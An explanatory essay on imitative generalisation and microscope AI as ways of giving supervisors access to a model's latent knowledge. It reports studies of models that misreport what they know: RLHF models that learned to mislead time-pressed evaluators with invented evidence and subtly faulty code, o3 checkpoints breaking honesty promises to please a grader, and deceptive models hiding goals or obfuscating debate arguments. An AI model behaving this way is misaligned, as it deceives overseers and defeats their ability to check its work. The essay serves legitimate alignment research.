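# Imitative generalisation and microscope AI: giving human supervisors access to what a model knows

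## What goes wrong when a model knows more than the people supervising it?

Imitative generalisation and microscope AI are two proposals from AI safety research for giving people access to what a machine-learning model has learned from its data. A model trained on more text, images or measurements than anyone could examine may learn facts and regularities that no person knows, and its supervisors then cannot easily tell whether its advice is good. Both proposals start from this problem, which researchers treat as part of scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the question of whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system. The overseer, or supervisor, may be a person working alone or with AI tools.

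### People can only mark what they can check

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, developers show it an example, compare its output with a label (the answer they want), and adjust the weights to slightly reduce the error, or loss. After many millions of repeats, the network usually does well on the examples, and often on new ones that resemble them. Language models first learn to predict the next word in a vast body of text, where the label is the word that actually comes next. Human judgement is added afterwards. In the method described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), people write good answers for the model to imitate and then rank outputs it has produced, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of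 output that ranks highly. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights.

Training on human labels is limited because supervisors can label only the questions they can answer. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, starts from this limit in her explainer, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), though a footnote relaxes it. People who cannot produce a good answer can still rank answers if they can recognise a good one. With AI help, they may only need to recognise a good explanation of a good answer, and some questions can be answered by experiment. Even so, Barnes thinks these methods are unlikely to cover everything a model might have learned.

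*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. Someone trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately forecasts the planets' positions many days ahead. The astronomers still have no theory of gravitation, even if the network's weights contain something equivalent to one. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's language model alignment team, calls this kind of knowledge inaccessible information. He informally defines information as accessible if people can check it, or if a model that learns to give checkable answers would reveal it as a by-product. All other information is inaccessible. For example, what Alice will say tomorrow is accessible because people can wait and listen, but her thoughts are inaccessible, even though a model that predicts her words well may well have to represent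 them.

Some evidence suggests that language models know more than they state. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model represents but may not report. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares two measures of a model's factual knowledge, one based on its outputs and one on its internal workings. The internal measure was higher in all three models tested, with an average relative gap of 40%. The experiment used questions whose answers the researchers could look up, so it does not measure how much a model knows that no human does.

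Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a superhuman AI's advantage is more likely to lie in facts about the world that people haven't learned than in better calculation, which was the main focus of early theoretical work on oversight. They point out that no physical machine is likely to solve the hardest computational problems in their worst cases. If a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to do so, it has probably learned something about which cases nature produces.

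### A bill that nobody can evaluate

In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano gives the example of an infrastructure bill. A model could easily draft one, but a thousand people reading two drafts might be unable to say which was better. To make the example concrete, suppose one draft pays for a levee along a river. The model has trained on decades of soil surveys, rainfall records and repair logs from thousands of rivers, and has learned that levees on this kind of ground stand for about fifteen years and then give way in a wet spring. No engineer has noticed this pattern. The levee is cheap and quick to build, and it passes every test engineers know how to run, so they approve it.

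Training that rewards drafts engineers approve will tend to produce such drafts, and the fifteen-year failure does not affect the score. This can happen without malice, but a model with aims of its own could exploit the same blind spot on purpose, which is the case that worries Barnes most.

Supervisors could wait and judge a model's work by its results, though for the levee that would mean waiting for a flood. Waiting makes the work easier to judge, but it also leaves more room to manipulate what the judge sees. Christiano discusses this trade-off using the example of an email that an AI writes on someone's behalf. That person can judge the email on sight, after the reply arrives, or by the state of the friendship three years later. To illustrate the risk of manipulation, Christiano imagines an AI that builds a nice little village in front of the camera while things go badly everywhere else.

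The easier remedy is to ask the model, "Will this levee fail?" If it has learned the pattern, it will give the engineers a truthful answer.

### Honest reports and human-like answers

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano describes the obvious way to get honest answers from a model, which he calls the naive strategy. Developers train the model on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it will answer other questions honestly too. For example, if the model bought a stock because it inferred that executives were in talks and therefore expected a merger, it should tell us about the talks.

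The same training can produce two quite different behaviours. A model might learn to report its own best estimate, which Christiano calls the intended policy. Or it might learn to predict what a person would say and give that answer. This is one form of what Christiano calls the instrumental policy, which is to answer in whatever way gets a low loss. Barnes describes the result as "human-like" answers, which the model gives even when it knows a different answer is best.

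Training cannot separate a model that reports its own best estimate from one that reports what a supervisor would say. Let D be the labelled questions and D′ the new questions that people actually care about. For a question x, let m(x) be the model's best estimate and h(x) the answer a supervisor would give. Training penalises any gap between the model's output and h(x) for every x in D. Developers chose D because people get those questions right, and a capable model gets them right too, so m(x) = h(x) throughout D. A model that outputs m and a model that outputs h therefore have identical losses, and training does not push the network from one towards the other. Both answer yes to "Is the ground here clay?", which is in D. "Will the levee fail within twenty years?" is in D′ and has no label. The honest model answers yes, while the other answers no because the engineers would. The Alignment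 Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows the same split with a diamond on a pedestal, where a "direct translator" and a "human simulator" agree until someone takes the diamond and the camera image stays the same.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose the engineers mislabel 20 questions in 1,000, always because of the same misconception. The honest model loses marks on all 20, so training favours a model that has learned the misconception and loses none.

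In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both halves of this argument. They define an honest answer as the one the model itself considers most probable, which may differ from the true one. They prove that if evaluators make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally under the training objective, including in new conditions, will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest model. In their code review example, a human engineer labels all the training code correctly. The model may have learned to spot bad code or to spot code the engineer would reject, and the difference shows up only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. Training on correct labels may still produce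 an honest model, but the second theorem shows that this is not guaranteed.

So what decides? Some standard vocabulary helps. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every case comes independently from the same source, so that the test resembles the training. Under distribution shift it does not. Barnes's illustration is a classifier of dog breeds whose training photographs show huskies only on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" and "a husky is a picture with a lot of white at the bottom" fit those photographs equally well, and they part company at the first husky on grass. In statistical terms the two hypotheses have the same likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. They differ in their prior, which is how plausible a hypothesis is before anyone has seen the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

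P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis)

When the likelihoods are equal, the choice between rules depends on the prior. A person would reject the snow rule at once because their prior for it is low. A network's architecture and training method give it something like a prior too, by making some solutions easier to reach than others, but Barnes told Filan that there is no particular reason to believe this prior is a good one.

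Optimists think models will learn to answer questions honestly and as well as they can, because this looks like a simple, natural thing to learn. Christiano reports that many of the machine-learning researchers he has talked to expect this of capable models, but he is less sure. A model that has to predict people anyway already has the machinery to give human-like answers, but it may need more to translate its internal picture into an honest report. He also doesn't think it is enough to check the answers for consistency with one another. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposed testing by experiment whether models learn to answer honestly, which Christiano knew of nobody planning to do at the time.

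### What happens when approval is the target

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models on signals built to resemble human approval. They then gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also became easier to fool. On the reading questions, with one of the two reward signals, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and for programs it rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty code that still passed the few simple tests an evaluator would think to run. These results don't show that the models knew the right answers, but they do show that ordinary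 training can raise approval without much improving correctness when judges are short of time.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides more direct evidence. It starts from the same ambiguity: a model that pursues the grader's verdict and a model that pursues the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended thing. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model further on invented documents about the grader. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a coding task. A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, broke the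 promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment concerns promises, not reports of hidden knowledge, and users never interacted with this version of o3. But human-like answers require the same strong sensitivity to what the grader wants, and here that sensitivity grew as training went on.

### Stronger supervisors, or a look inside

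One response is to strengthen the supervisor. Amplification extends a person's judgement by letting AI assistants answer sub-questions. To help someone choose a holiday, for example, one assistant looks up flights, another the climate, and another the travel rules. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. A second model might tell the engineers that the levee will fail and, if it could support that claim, get the bill rejected.

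Both methods have trouble with the levee case, however. Christiano gives the example of the Eiffel Tower's height, which nobody can work out by splitting the question into smaller ones; somebody has to go and look. Similarly, Barnes points out that if a debating model's only ground for a claim is that a rule of thumb has worked across all its training data, the judge would have to go through the data to check it, every time such a claim came up. Judges also err, and Lechner and colleagues prove that in some problems each misjudged debate can lead the learner to make several mistakes, where learning from ordinary labels would lead to about one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

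The other response is to look inside the model. As a network processes an input, each internal layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. Interpretability tries to work out from these and from the weights what the network represents and computes. Christiano hopes that an AI which keeps the camera on the nice village must somewhere represent what lies outside the frame, so that good enough tools could find the mismatch between what it represents and what the camera shows. But interpretability tools can fail. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal states and had been nearly perfect at catching a model trained to sabotage code on cue. It did no better than chance on their own misleading models.

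Imitative generalisation and microscope AI both aim to give supervisors access to what the model knows. Imitative generalisation searches from the start for a readable object that people find plausible and that explains the data. Christiano compares this object to a reference manual, which people then use to answer the new questions themselves. In microscope AI, people first train an ordinary predictive network and then study it with interpretability tools, and nobody acts on the network's own outputs. In the levee case, the engineers would either receive a manual with an entry on that kind of ground or look for the pattern in a network that had already learned it.

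## How does imitative generalisation work?

In ordinary training, the network determines how to generalise from old data to new questions. In imitative generalisation, people decide this instead, answering new questions with the help of a manual, z, found by a search. Networks then imitate those people so that the same amount of human time covers more questions. Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2020 as "learning the prior". Beth Barnes presented a simplified version under the present name in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, which describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

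### A prior that nobody chose

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) starts with a forecasting problem. D holds questions from the last few years with their answers, and D′ holds questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The usual method is to fit a network to D and run it on D′. Many networks can fit D, and the details of training determine which one comes out. It may be the one with the smallest weights, the one that step-by-step adjustment reaches most easily, or the one that copes best when training switches off random parts of it. These tendencies act as a prior, though nobody chose them as sensible beliefs about the world. Christiano objects that none of them gives results close to what a person would ideally believe after learning from all of D.

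One might think that a poor prior only wastes data. There is a mathematical reason for thinking so, which Christiano takes up in a companion essay. A prior P is "universal" if, for any other computable prior Q, there is a constant c above zero such that

P(x) > c × Q(x) for every possible sequence of data x.

The constant may be tiny, but it does not shrink as data accumulate, so with enough data any two universal priors make the same predictions. Christiano thinks much the same reasoning applies to large networks, which can represent a very wide range of patterns.

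The problem arises earlier, while data are still limited. If a prior is badly suited to describing the world, the best explanation under it may be an indirect one that describes a reasoner with a better prior and relies on that reasoner's predictions. Christiano compares such a prior to a programming language in which every character has to be repeated ten times. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a program takes 10,000 characters in a good language and 100,000 in the repetitive one. A programmer could instead use the repetitive language to write an interpreter for the good language in 10,000 characters, then write the program in the good language, for a total of 20,000.

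In a trained network, the counterpart of the interpreter could have its own goals. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition, gives two reasons this worries Christiano. First, the network may learn to give the human-like answers described in the previous section, which may be simpler to learn than truthful ones because they depend only on things the trainers can check. Second, a great many final goals would give a model a reason to predict well during training, and a model with one of those goals may stop predicting well once it concludes that nobody will correct it any more. Christiano is unsure how serious either problem is in practice. He favours giving the system a good enough prior from the start, so that a reasoner inside it offers no advantage.

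### From two warm-ups to an objective

If D and D′ are small and human-level forecasts are good enough, no machine learning is necessary. A person can read all of D, learn from it, and answer the questions in D′. An engineer could do this for the levee if there were few enough repair logs.

Christiano's next case keeps D small but makes D′ too large for people to answer in full. People answer a random sample of D′, and a network learns to predict their answers and handles the rest. People still do the generalising from D to D′. The network only has to generalise to cases from the same distribution as its training data (the IID setting), where networks are reliable.

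In the cases that matter, D is also too large. It may hold billions of examples, while a person has time for a few pages of background reading. So Christiano supplies the pages. They are z, and they might contain some explicit forecasting models, a few background assumptions and guesses for a range of numbers. A person with z in hand can do two manageable jobs. They can judge how plausible z is on its face, and they can take z on trust and judge how likely an answer y is for a question x. The search looks for the z with the highest value of

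log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D.

This is Bayes' rule again, with logarithms turning the product of prior and likelihood into a sum. If the examples are independent given z, the likelihood is the product of the terms P(y | x, z), so its logarithm is also a sum. The z with the highest total is z*, the manual that a person would consider most probable if they could update on all of D.

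Assuming independence makes the work feasible because a person never has to think about more than one example at a time. However, real data can violate this assumption. If forty levees failed in the same storm, the sum counts the failures as forty separate pieces of evidence unless z mentions the storm.

A search may try a huge number of manuals, so a network soon takes over most of the judging. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, asked what would stop that network from storing facts about D internally, which would make z unnecessary. Christiano answered that the network is trained to match what people say given z, not the true answers. Extra knowledge about levees doesn't improve its training score if a person reading z would not have known it. Only z changes to fit the data, so whatever the system learns from D has to go into z.

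Christiano saw two large problems from the start. Finding z* may be much harder than fitting a network to D directly, and someone with a few pages of notes will not forecast as well as someone who has practised on D for years, let alone a network. To address the second problem, Christiano would let z grow into something like a library and use amplification or debate to help people consult it. Two models could argue about what the library implies for a given question, citing short passages, and the judge would never read most of it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a person who may use Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question.

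Assistants that can search a library could perhaps search D itself instead of using z. But they would then have to go back over the data at every dispute about a rule of thumb, as described earlier for debate, whereas imitative generalisation goes through the data once. In an example Barnes gave Filan, two debaters disagree about whether to solve a physics problem using conservation of energy or by adding up forces, and they can look up in z which approach has worked better on such problems.

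### Barnes's procedure

Barnes's version leaves out amplification and debate, and uses three trained models. The first imitates people's judgements of how plausible a manual is. The second imitates their judgements of how likely an answer is, given a manual, on questions from D. The third does the same for questions from D′, with the manual fixed at z*.

1. People look at a range of candidate manuals and judge how plausible each one is. They also look at questions from D and judge how plausible the known answer is if the manual is right. The first two models train on these judgements.
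2. A search looks for the manual with the highest total, adding the plausibility score to the sum of the answer scores over D.
3. As the search moves to new manuals, people judge those too, and the two models train again on the fresh judgements.
4. When the search has settled on z*, people use it to answer a sample of questions from D′. The final model trains on their answers and then handles the other questions in D′.

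Step 3 matters because a search tends to find candidates that its score overrates. The plausibility model has trained on manuals people have already seen, so it may overrate some odd kind that nobody has yet judged. Fresh judgements near the current z correct this error. They also keep the task IID, since the model is then scoring manuals of the sort it trained on. Christiano notes that this also reduces the work, because the models need to be accurate only near the current z.

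People cannot sensibly put a number on the probability of a manual, so Barnes has them compare two manuals and pick the more plausible one, or do the same with two examples. A model then learns to score each item so that the items people prefer score higher. The differences between scores are enough for the search, because adding the same amount to every manual's score does not change which one scores highest.

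The sizes of the differences do matter, though, because the objective adds plausibility to fit, which requires knowing how much plausibility is worth how much fit. Comparisons show these sizes less well than they show the order. If every rater prefers manual A to manual B, the ratings do not show whether A is a hundred times more plausible or a billion times.

So far z has been one set of claims. Christiano intends it to express uncertainty too: a z about an epidemic might state that each case infects between two and three others, with every value in that range equally likely. In this version the plausibility term becomes a penalty for how far the beliefs in z depart from the beliefs people started with. The measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

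score(z) = (average log probability of D under the hypotheses in z) − KL(z ‖ prior)

The beliefs that maximise this score are the ones Bayes' rule gives after an update on all of D. Barnes's appendix draws the same correspondence. The match is exact only if the fit term averages the logarithms, as it does here. If people blend the hypotheses into one forecast per question and the score uses the logarithm of that forecast, the best z can differ from the Bayesian answer.

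*Notes on Learning the Prior* doubts that the full version is achievable. It finds that every concrete description of the method so far looks like a search for the single most probable z, although Barnes told Filan that this was not the intention. Relying on a single z could mislead the engineers. Suppose the records make it 60% likely that levees of this kind fail because clay shrinks, and 40% likely that they fail because animals burrow into them. The most probable manual would mention only the clay, and the engineers might then approve a levee on sandy ground full of burrows.

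### The huskies, with numbers

Barnes illustrates the procedure with the dog photographs from the previous section, in which every husky in D stands on snow. The labellers know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. Here z is a set of written instructions for labelling photographs.

This example uses invented numbers to compare two candidate instructions on 100 training photographs of huskies. "A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" has a log prior of −10. "A husky is a picture with white pixels in the lower half" has a log prior of −30, because people who know anything about animals find it an absurd description of a breed. The white-pixel rule fits the photographs slightly better, with a log likelihood of −10 compared with −12 for the wolf-like rule. The snow is always easy to see, but some of the huskies are half hidden or badly lit, so people who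 follow the wolf-like rule hesitate over them.

The wolf-like rule wins with a total of −10 − 12 = −22, against −30 − 10 = −40 for the white-pixel rule. Likelihood alone would have selected the white-pixel rule, because the photographs favour it by about seven to one, but people's prior favours the wolf-like rule by nearly 500 million to one. Labellers then apply the wolf-like rule to D′, where they see a fluffy, wolf-like dog on grass and label it a husky.

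The prior enters the sum once, however, and each new photograph adds to the fit. If the white-pixel rule keeps its advantage of 2 points for every 100 photographs, the totals change like this:

| Training photographs of huskies | Wolf-like dog | White pixels below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −22 | −40 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −130 |
| 2,000 | −250 | −230 |

The rules tie at 1,000 photographs, and beyond that the wrong one scores higher. The number of photographs needed for a tie also depends on how accurately the prior gap is estimated. If comparisons between manuals had given a gap of 5 points when people's real beliefs imply 20, the rules would tie at 250 photographs.

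Evidence should eventually outweigh a prior, so the arithmetic is correct. The problem is that D contains no evidence against the white-pixel rule. Three photographs of huskies on grass would nearly close the gap. If the rule gives each one a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a husky, each lowers the rule's score by about 7 points, and three lower it by 21. A better manual might also close the gap by raising its own score, for example with a line about pale eyes and curled tails that helps people label the badly lit photographs.

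Systematic mistakes in the labels are harder to deal with, because more data of the same kind do not help. Such data favour the wrong manual, just as they favour the wrong model in ordinary training. With each batch, a manual that includes an instruction to copy the engineers' misconceptions scores better relative to the truthful one. People can read the manual, so they can still reject it by giving it a prior of zero, and then no amount of data will get it selected. But they have to recognise that it contains such an instruction.

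Barnes points out that the example is also unrealistic because in real life someone would give the labellers a guide to dog breeds, or let them look through D and take notes. Imitative generalisation is for cases where no guide exists and the patterns are too complicated for people to pick up from examples. It also relies on models that are good enough to imitate human judgement when they have plenty of IID examples. With weaker models, the answers on D′ will reflect both what people can do and what the models can do.

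### Rare failures survive

The final model is still a neural network with a prior that nobody chose. An early commenter on Christiano's post asked whether the method had only moved the problem to this model. Christiano replied that people can label as many random samples from D′ as they like, and that networks do well when test cases come from the same source as training cases. The prior causes harm when the source changes, and people have already dealt with that change by labelling samples from D′.

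In the same thread, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a model could misbehave even if it cannot tell training from use. If it trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool, it could give a catastrophic answer at random, with probability 1/(10N) each time. If N = 1,000, the chance that it gives no catastrophic answers during training is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. The chance of at least one in the next 10,000 questions is about 63%. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, agreed that IID training would give the right behaviour with unlimited data, but that with a finite amount it can still produce a deceptive model that misbehaves some small fraction of the time.

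Christiano accepted that IID training limits only average error, and that something else has to deal with failures too rare to turn up in training. He regards that as a separate problem of robustness, which might be solved by some form of adversarial training, where developers deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail. On his account, imitative generalisation adds the knowledge needed to recognise a failure. Without z, the engineers could test a model on a million levees and not know which of its answers were bad.

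That seems a fair division of labour, as long as nobody treats the method as a complete safety scheme. Christiano made a similar concession years later, when another reader asked whether an image classifier built this way would still misclassify adversarial examples, which are images with small changes made deliberately to cause errors. He said it would, for the same reasons that existing classifiers do.

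*Notes on Learning the Prior* challenges the IID assumption more strongly. Data do not really come from a fixed distribution, and next year's questions will differ from this year's in ways a model might detect. The model could learn to track the date, or to notice when developers can no longer modify it. The *Notes* also quote an opinion from Rohin Shah's AI alignment newsletter that a system with an incentive to generalise as people do may still have the goal of gaining power, and give human-like generalisations only as a means to it. Imitative generalisation was partly a response to the worry about hidden goals, but it offers little protection against them. It helps with the other worry, about answers that nobody can check.

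### Why a plausible explanation is not enough

A commenter on Barnes's post suggested a simpler scheme, which would train an oracle to predict the future and explain its reasoning, reward it for correct predictions, and penalise explanations that sound fishy. The commenter asked whether imitative generalisation was any different.

The reply was that nothing in the simpler scheme ties the oracle's explanation to the reasoning behind its prediction. Suppose the oracle detects the pattern in the soil and predicts that a levee will fail, but explains that the cement is old. The prediction is correct and the explanation sounds reasonable, so the oracle gets its full reward. The engineers then replace the cement, or approve another levee on the same ground with new cement. The explanation hasn't helped them anticipate what the oracle will predict next.

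In imitative generalisation, the answers come from the manual, z. If the manual attributes levee failure to old cement, people who use it will predict that old levees on good ground will fail and new levees on bad ground will hold. These predictions won't match the records, so the manual's score will fall. A manual that attributes failure to the soil scores higher because people who use it get more answers right. Agreeable falsehoods in a manual therefore lower the second term of the objective, at least where D covers the cases in which they mislead.

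During the search, a network stands in for most of the human readers, so z is tied to what people can understand only as far as the network imitates them accurately. Steiner raised the possibility that a manual could contain patterns that no person would understand but that push the network towards correct answers. Christiano replied that z is only there to help a person predict, so unintelligible text should bring no benefit. This is right if the imitation is perfect. Otherwise, it depends on step 3, where real people check that they would give those answers from that text, catching the network's errors.

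### Can people judge a whole manual?

The same commenter pointed out, as an objection to Barnes's proposal, that people are poor at assigning probabilities even to simple statements, which is one reason they need science. One reply in the thread was that science works mostly by collecting more data, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit the data they have. Another was that no available prior is better than the best judgement of a person with AI assistance, who could adopt the network's own prior if they came to think it was better. The best available prior may still not be good enough, and the husky figures show how much can depend on the prior.

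The task is harder when z is long. In *Learning the smooth prior*, written while he was a safety researcher at DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving considers a z made up of many separate statements. Suppose four of them are different ways of saying that a husky is a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, and each has a probability of 0.9. Because they are either all true or all false, the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. Adding "Tomatoes are usually red", also with a probability of 0.9, lowers the joint probability to about 0.8, because tomatoes have nothing to do with huskies. A long chain of statements, each only slightly different from the one before, connects the husky statements to the tomato statement. A person can see how neighbouring statements are related, but the plausibility of z depends on how all of them are related at once.

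*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that people cannot, in general, judge a few statements at a time and have a formula combine the results, although this would help. In its first example, the three claims are "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Any two are both true with probability ¼, when the roll is 1, and then the third is true as well. If the last claim is instead "the roll is 2 or 3", any two are still both true with probability ¼, but all three can never be true together. Someone who checks only pairs therefore cannot tell whether a set of claims is contradictory, so a dishonest debater could pass off a contradictory manual as plausible.

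Shah thought ordinary debate could handle the problem. Two debaters who disagree about the probability of z would split it in half, find the half where they disagree, and repeat this until they reached a single sentence for a person to judge. Irving objected that judging only one or two sentences at the end assumes that small groups of sentences are enough. Shah conceded that a person could not immediately tell how likely a sentence is given the rest of z, but he expected further debate to settle it, with the debaters quoting from the rest of z as they would from any large reference work. Irving replied that neither of them knew what such a debate would look like, and took this as evidence that a workable protocol may not exist, or may at least take work to find.

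Barnes's use of comparisons makes this somewhat easier, since people need only judge whether a change to z makes it more or less plausible. But a changed sentence may still conflict with something hundreds of pages away. Irving hoped that most dependence between statements might be local enough to approximate with a safety margin, but was not sure that the scheme would work at all.

### The manual that refers everything to the network

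Barnes described to Filan a very short manual that tells people to run the big network trained on D and copy its output. This manual would fit D very well, since people who follow it get nearly every answer in D right. But when they move to D′, they are still trusting a network without knowing how it will behave on new questions.

Only the human prior counts against this manual, and people would have to assign it a very low probability because it explains nothing. If readable manuals fit the data even slightly worse than the network does, the advantage of copying the network grows with every example and eventually outweighs any fixed penalty, as with the white pixels. Barnes therefore set a demanding condition for success. Whenever the network contains structure that could be explained to people, a manual that explains it has to score higher than one that refers them to the black box. She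 thought this might be achievable, but found it very unclear how to represent z so that such a manual exists and a search can find it. She thought none of the versions she and Christiano had in mind in 2021 was likely to work as it stood.

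## Can everything a network has learned be written in a form people can use?

Barnes regards the form of z as the core difficulty of imitative generalisation. She and Christiano have considered making z plain text, a network with written notes on its parts, or a text so long that another model has to produce it piece by piece.

### What plain text leaves out

In his original post, Christiano called text "universal" in some sense, if debate or amplification works at all. But he thought complex beliefs might need a text many orders of magnitude larger than the network that makes predictions from it, and gave the example of a z trillions of words long. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 33,000 years to read one trillion words.

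Finding the text is also hard. Ordinary training relies on a gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss. Words can't be slightly increased, so text has no such gradient. If a manual blames levee failures on sand, its score doesn't show that "clay" would do better, so the search has to try other words and score each result. Barnes and Christiano suggest that people could guide the search by writing their own hypotheses or proposing changes to the current z. A model would learn to imitate their proposals, and the search would try only the kinds of change a person might think of. This narrows the search a great deal, but it could also exclude the patterns nobody would think of, which are the ones the method is meant to find. To address this, Christiano would also use amplification to extend people's proposals.

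Some skills are also hard to put into words. Barnes thinks it is probably much harder to explain how to recognise a breed of dog than to show someone examples. She also thinks labellers who look for listed features may do worse than people who recognise a breed without knowing how they do it. Pictures would help with dogs, because people see well. She is much less sure how to help people follow instructions about how proteins fold.

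### A network with notes on its parts

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes an alternative in which z is a neural network together with notes on what its parts do. For example, the notes might state that neuron 327 indicates dog ears and that the final neuron indicates a husky. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together. It can start from a network already trained on D, which will contain detectors for many useful features. To label a new photograph, people run the network and read the activations of the neurons described in the notes.

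An annotated network lets people leave some of the work unexplained. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the dog photographs. Written instructions for that person would have to explain how to go through the image pixel by pixel to calculate where the edges are, then how to build shapes from the edges. With an annotated network, the blind labeller needs to learn only that the detectors for a fluffy coat and pointed ears are active and the one for floppy ears is not. An engineer who has no feel for protein folding, or for a thousand soil variables at once, is in a similar position to the blind labeller.

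However, the notes may be false. Every husky in D stands on snow, so a network could contain a snow detector with the note "husky detector", and people who trusted the note would label all of D correctly. Fit to the data therefore gives no reason to prefer a true note. Barnes relies on the prior to rule out such errors. People judge the plausibility of the network and its notes together, and anyone who knows what a dog is would find it implausible that a husky detector fires whenever a snow detector is active, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat.

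The check covers only the levels of the network that people examine. Suppose the husky neuron draws on detectors labelled "ears", "tail" and "fluffy coat", but the coat detector really responds to the texture of snow. The connections between the labelled parts would still look sensible. People would find the mistake only if they examined the inside of the coat detector, which this form was supposed to make unnecessary, or if D contained fluffy dogs on grass. More generally, Barnes acknowledges that she does not know what kind of notes and weights would let a person understand a computation well enough to use all of its knowledge, or even to judge whether it is plausible.

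### A text that exists only on request

Christiano originally preferred to represent the text implicitly, without ever writing it out, using a second model, Mz, that would output the i-th word when given the number i. He doubted that a flat string of words would work, because producing it might be too hard for Mz. Instead he imagined a tree, in which Mz would output an explanation of a complicated object in terms of slightly simpler ones, then do the same for each of those, until it reached something a person could read. Mz would only have to unpack one object by one step at a time. If each object unpacks into ten others, twelve steps lead to a trillion readable pieces.

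The search cannot easily compare whole networks like Mz, so Christiano adds a latent code, a short list of numbers that stands for one candidate text and that Mz unpacks on demand. Changing the numbers slightly changes the text slightly, so the search has a gradient again. A model learns to build these codes from hypotheses that people propose, with amplification extending the proposals beyond what people could write unaided. Christiano hoped that this model would be fairly easy to train and that searching its codes would be easier than searching over ordinary networks. The search ends with a code that no person can read, and the readable z exists only as the text Mz would output if someone queried it.

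People would then need amplification or debate to consult z. Barnes explained to Filan that amplification scales up by training a model to imitate a person working with assistants, then using copies of that model as the new assistants. With each repetition, the model learns to imitate a deeper tree of questions.

Debate follows a single path down such a tree. One model's answer rests on a tree of supporting claims, and its opponent picks which branch to examine at each fork until they reach a claim that a person can check. With ten branches at each fork and six levels, the tree ends in a million claims, of which the judge reads one. If an opponent trained to win cannot reach a false claim, the judge has some reason to trust the rest.

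### Do the data have a small core?

A reader posting as jon_crescent asked Christiano what z would have to look like. In the easiest case, a few insights explain the data, as the laws of physics explain planetary movements. People could learn those insights and answer the questions in D′ themselves. If z is too large to read, people depend on trained assistants to consult it, and the reader worried that this would again mean trusting networks on unfamiliar questions.

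Christiano thought developers could avoid this by training the assistants on questions from D′ as well as D. He also argued that no part of z has to be new to them. If a passage is useless for every training question, a model arguing about the plausibility of z has an incentive to look it up, because the passage shows that z is more complicated than necessary.

He accepted that z should be a condensed version of the data, D, but expected it to be roughly as large as the network's weights, since the weights already condense D and z only has to compete with them. The planets are a favourable example because a few equations describe their motion. Neither side of the exchange had a measurement of how much of a large network's knowledge can be stated so briefly.

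The comment shows that Christiano had changed his view, about a year after the original post according to *Notes on Learning the Prior*. He had first imagined a z much larger than a network, with a network condensing it. He now thought z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary, unaligned network. His main reservation was that this seemed really hard, and perhaps only restated the original problem. For now, he was working on the case where people have plenty of time to study a z as large as the weights. If that could be solved, he expected the extension to people with limited time to be straightforward.

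Irving also thought that z would probably end up as the weights of a network, with statements produced only when someone asks for them. As he understood it, Christiano hoped that debate or amplification could reproduce the network's structure exactly, in steps people can follow. Irving doubted that this was practical. Where it failed, people would have to admit they were uncertain of the answer. *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether imitative generalisation would then reduce to microscope AI, since people would be interpreting a trained network in either case.

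### Flaws that neither debater can find

Christiano lost confidence in a huge z partly because of a problem with debate itself. The judge can trust a million claims after reading one only if the opponent knows which branch contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by making what they call an obfuscated argument, which is long and has only a few false steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can tell which steps are false.

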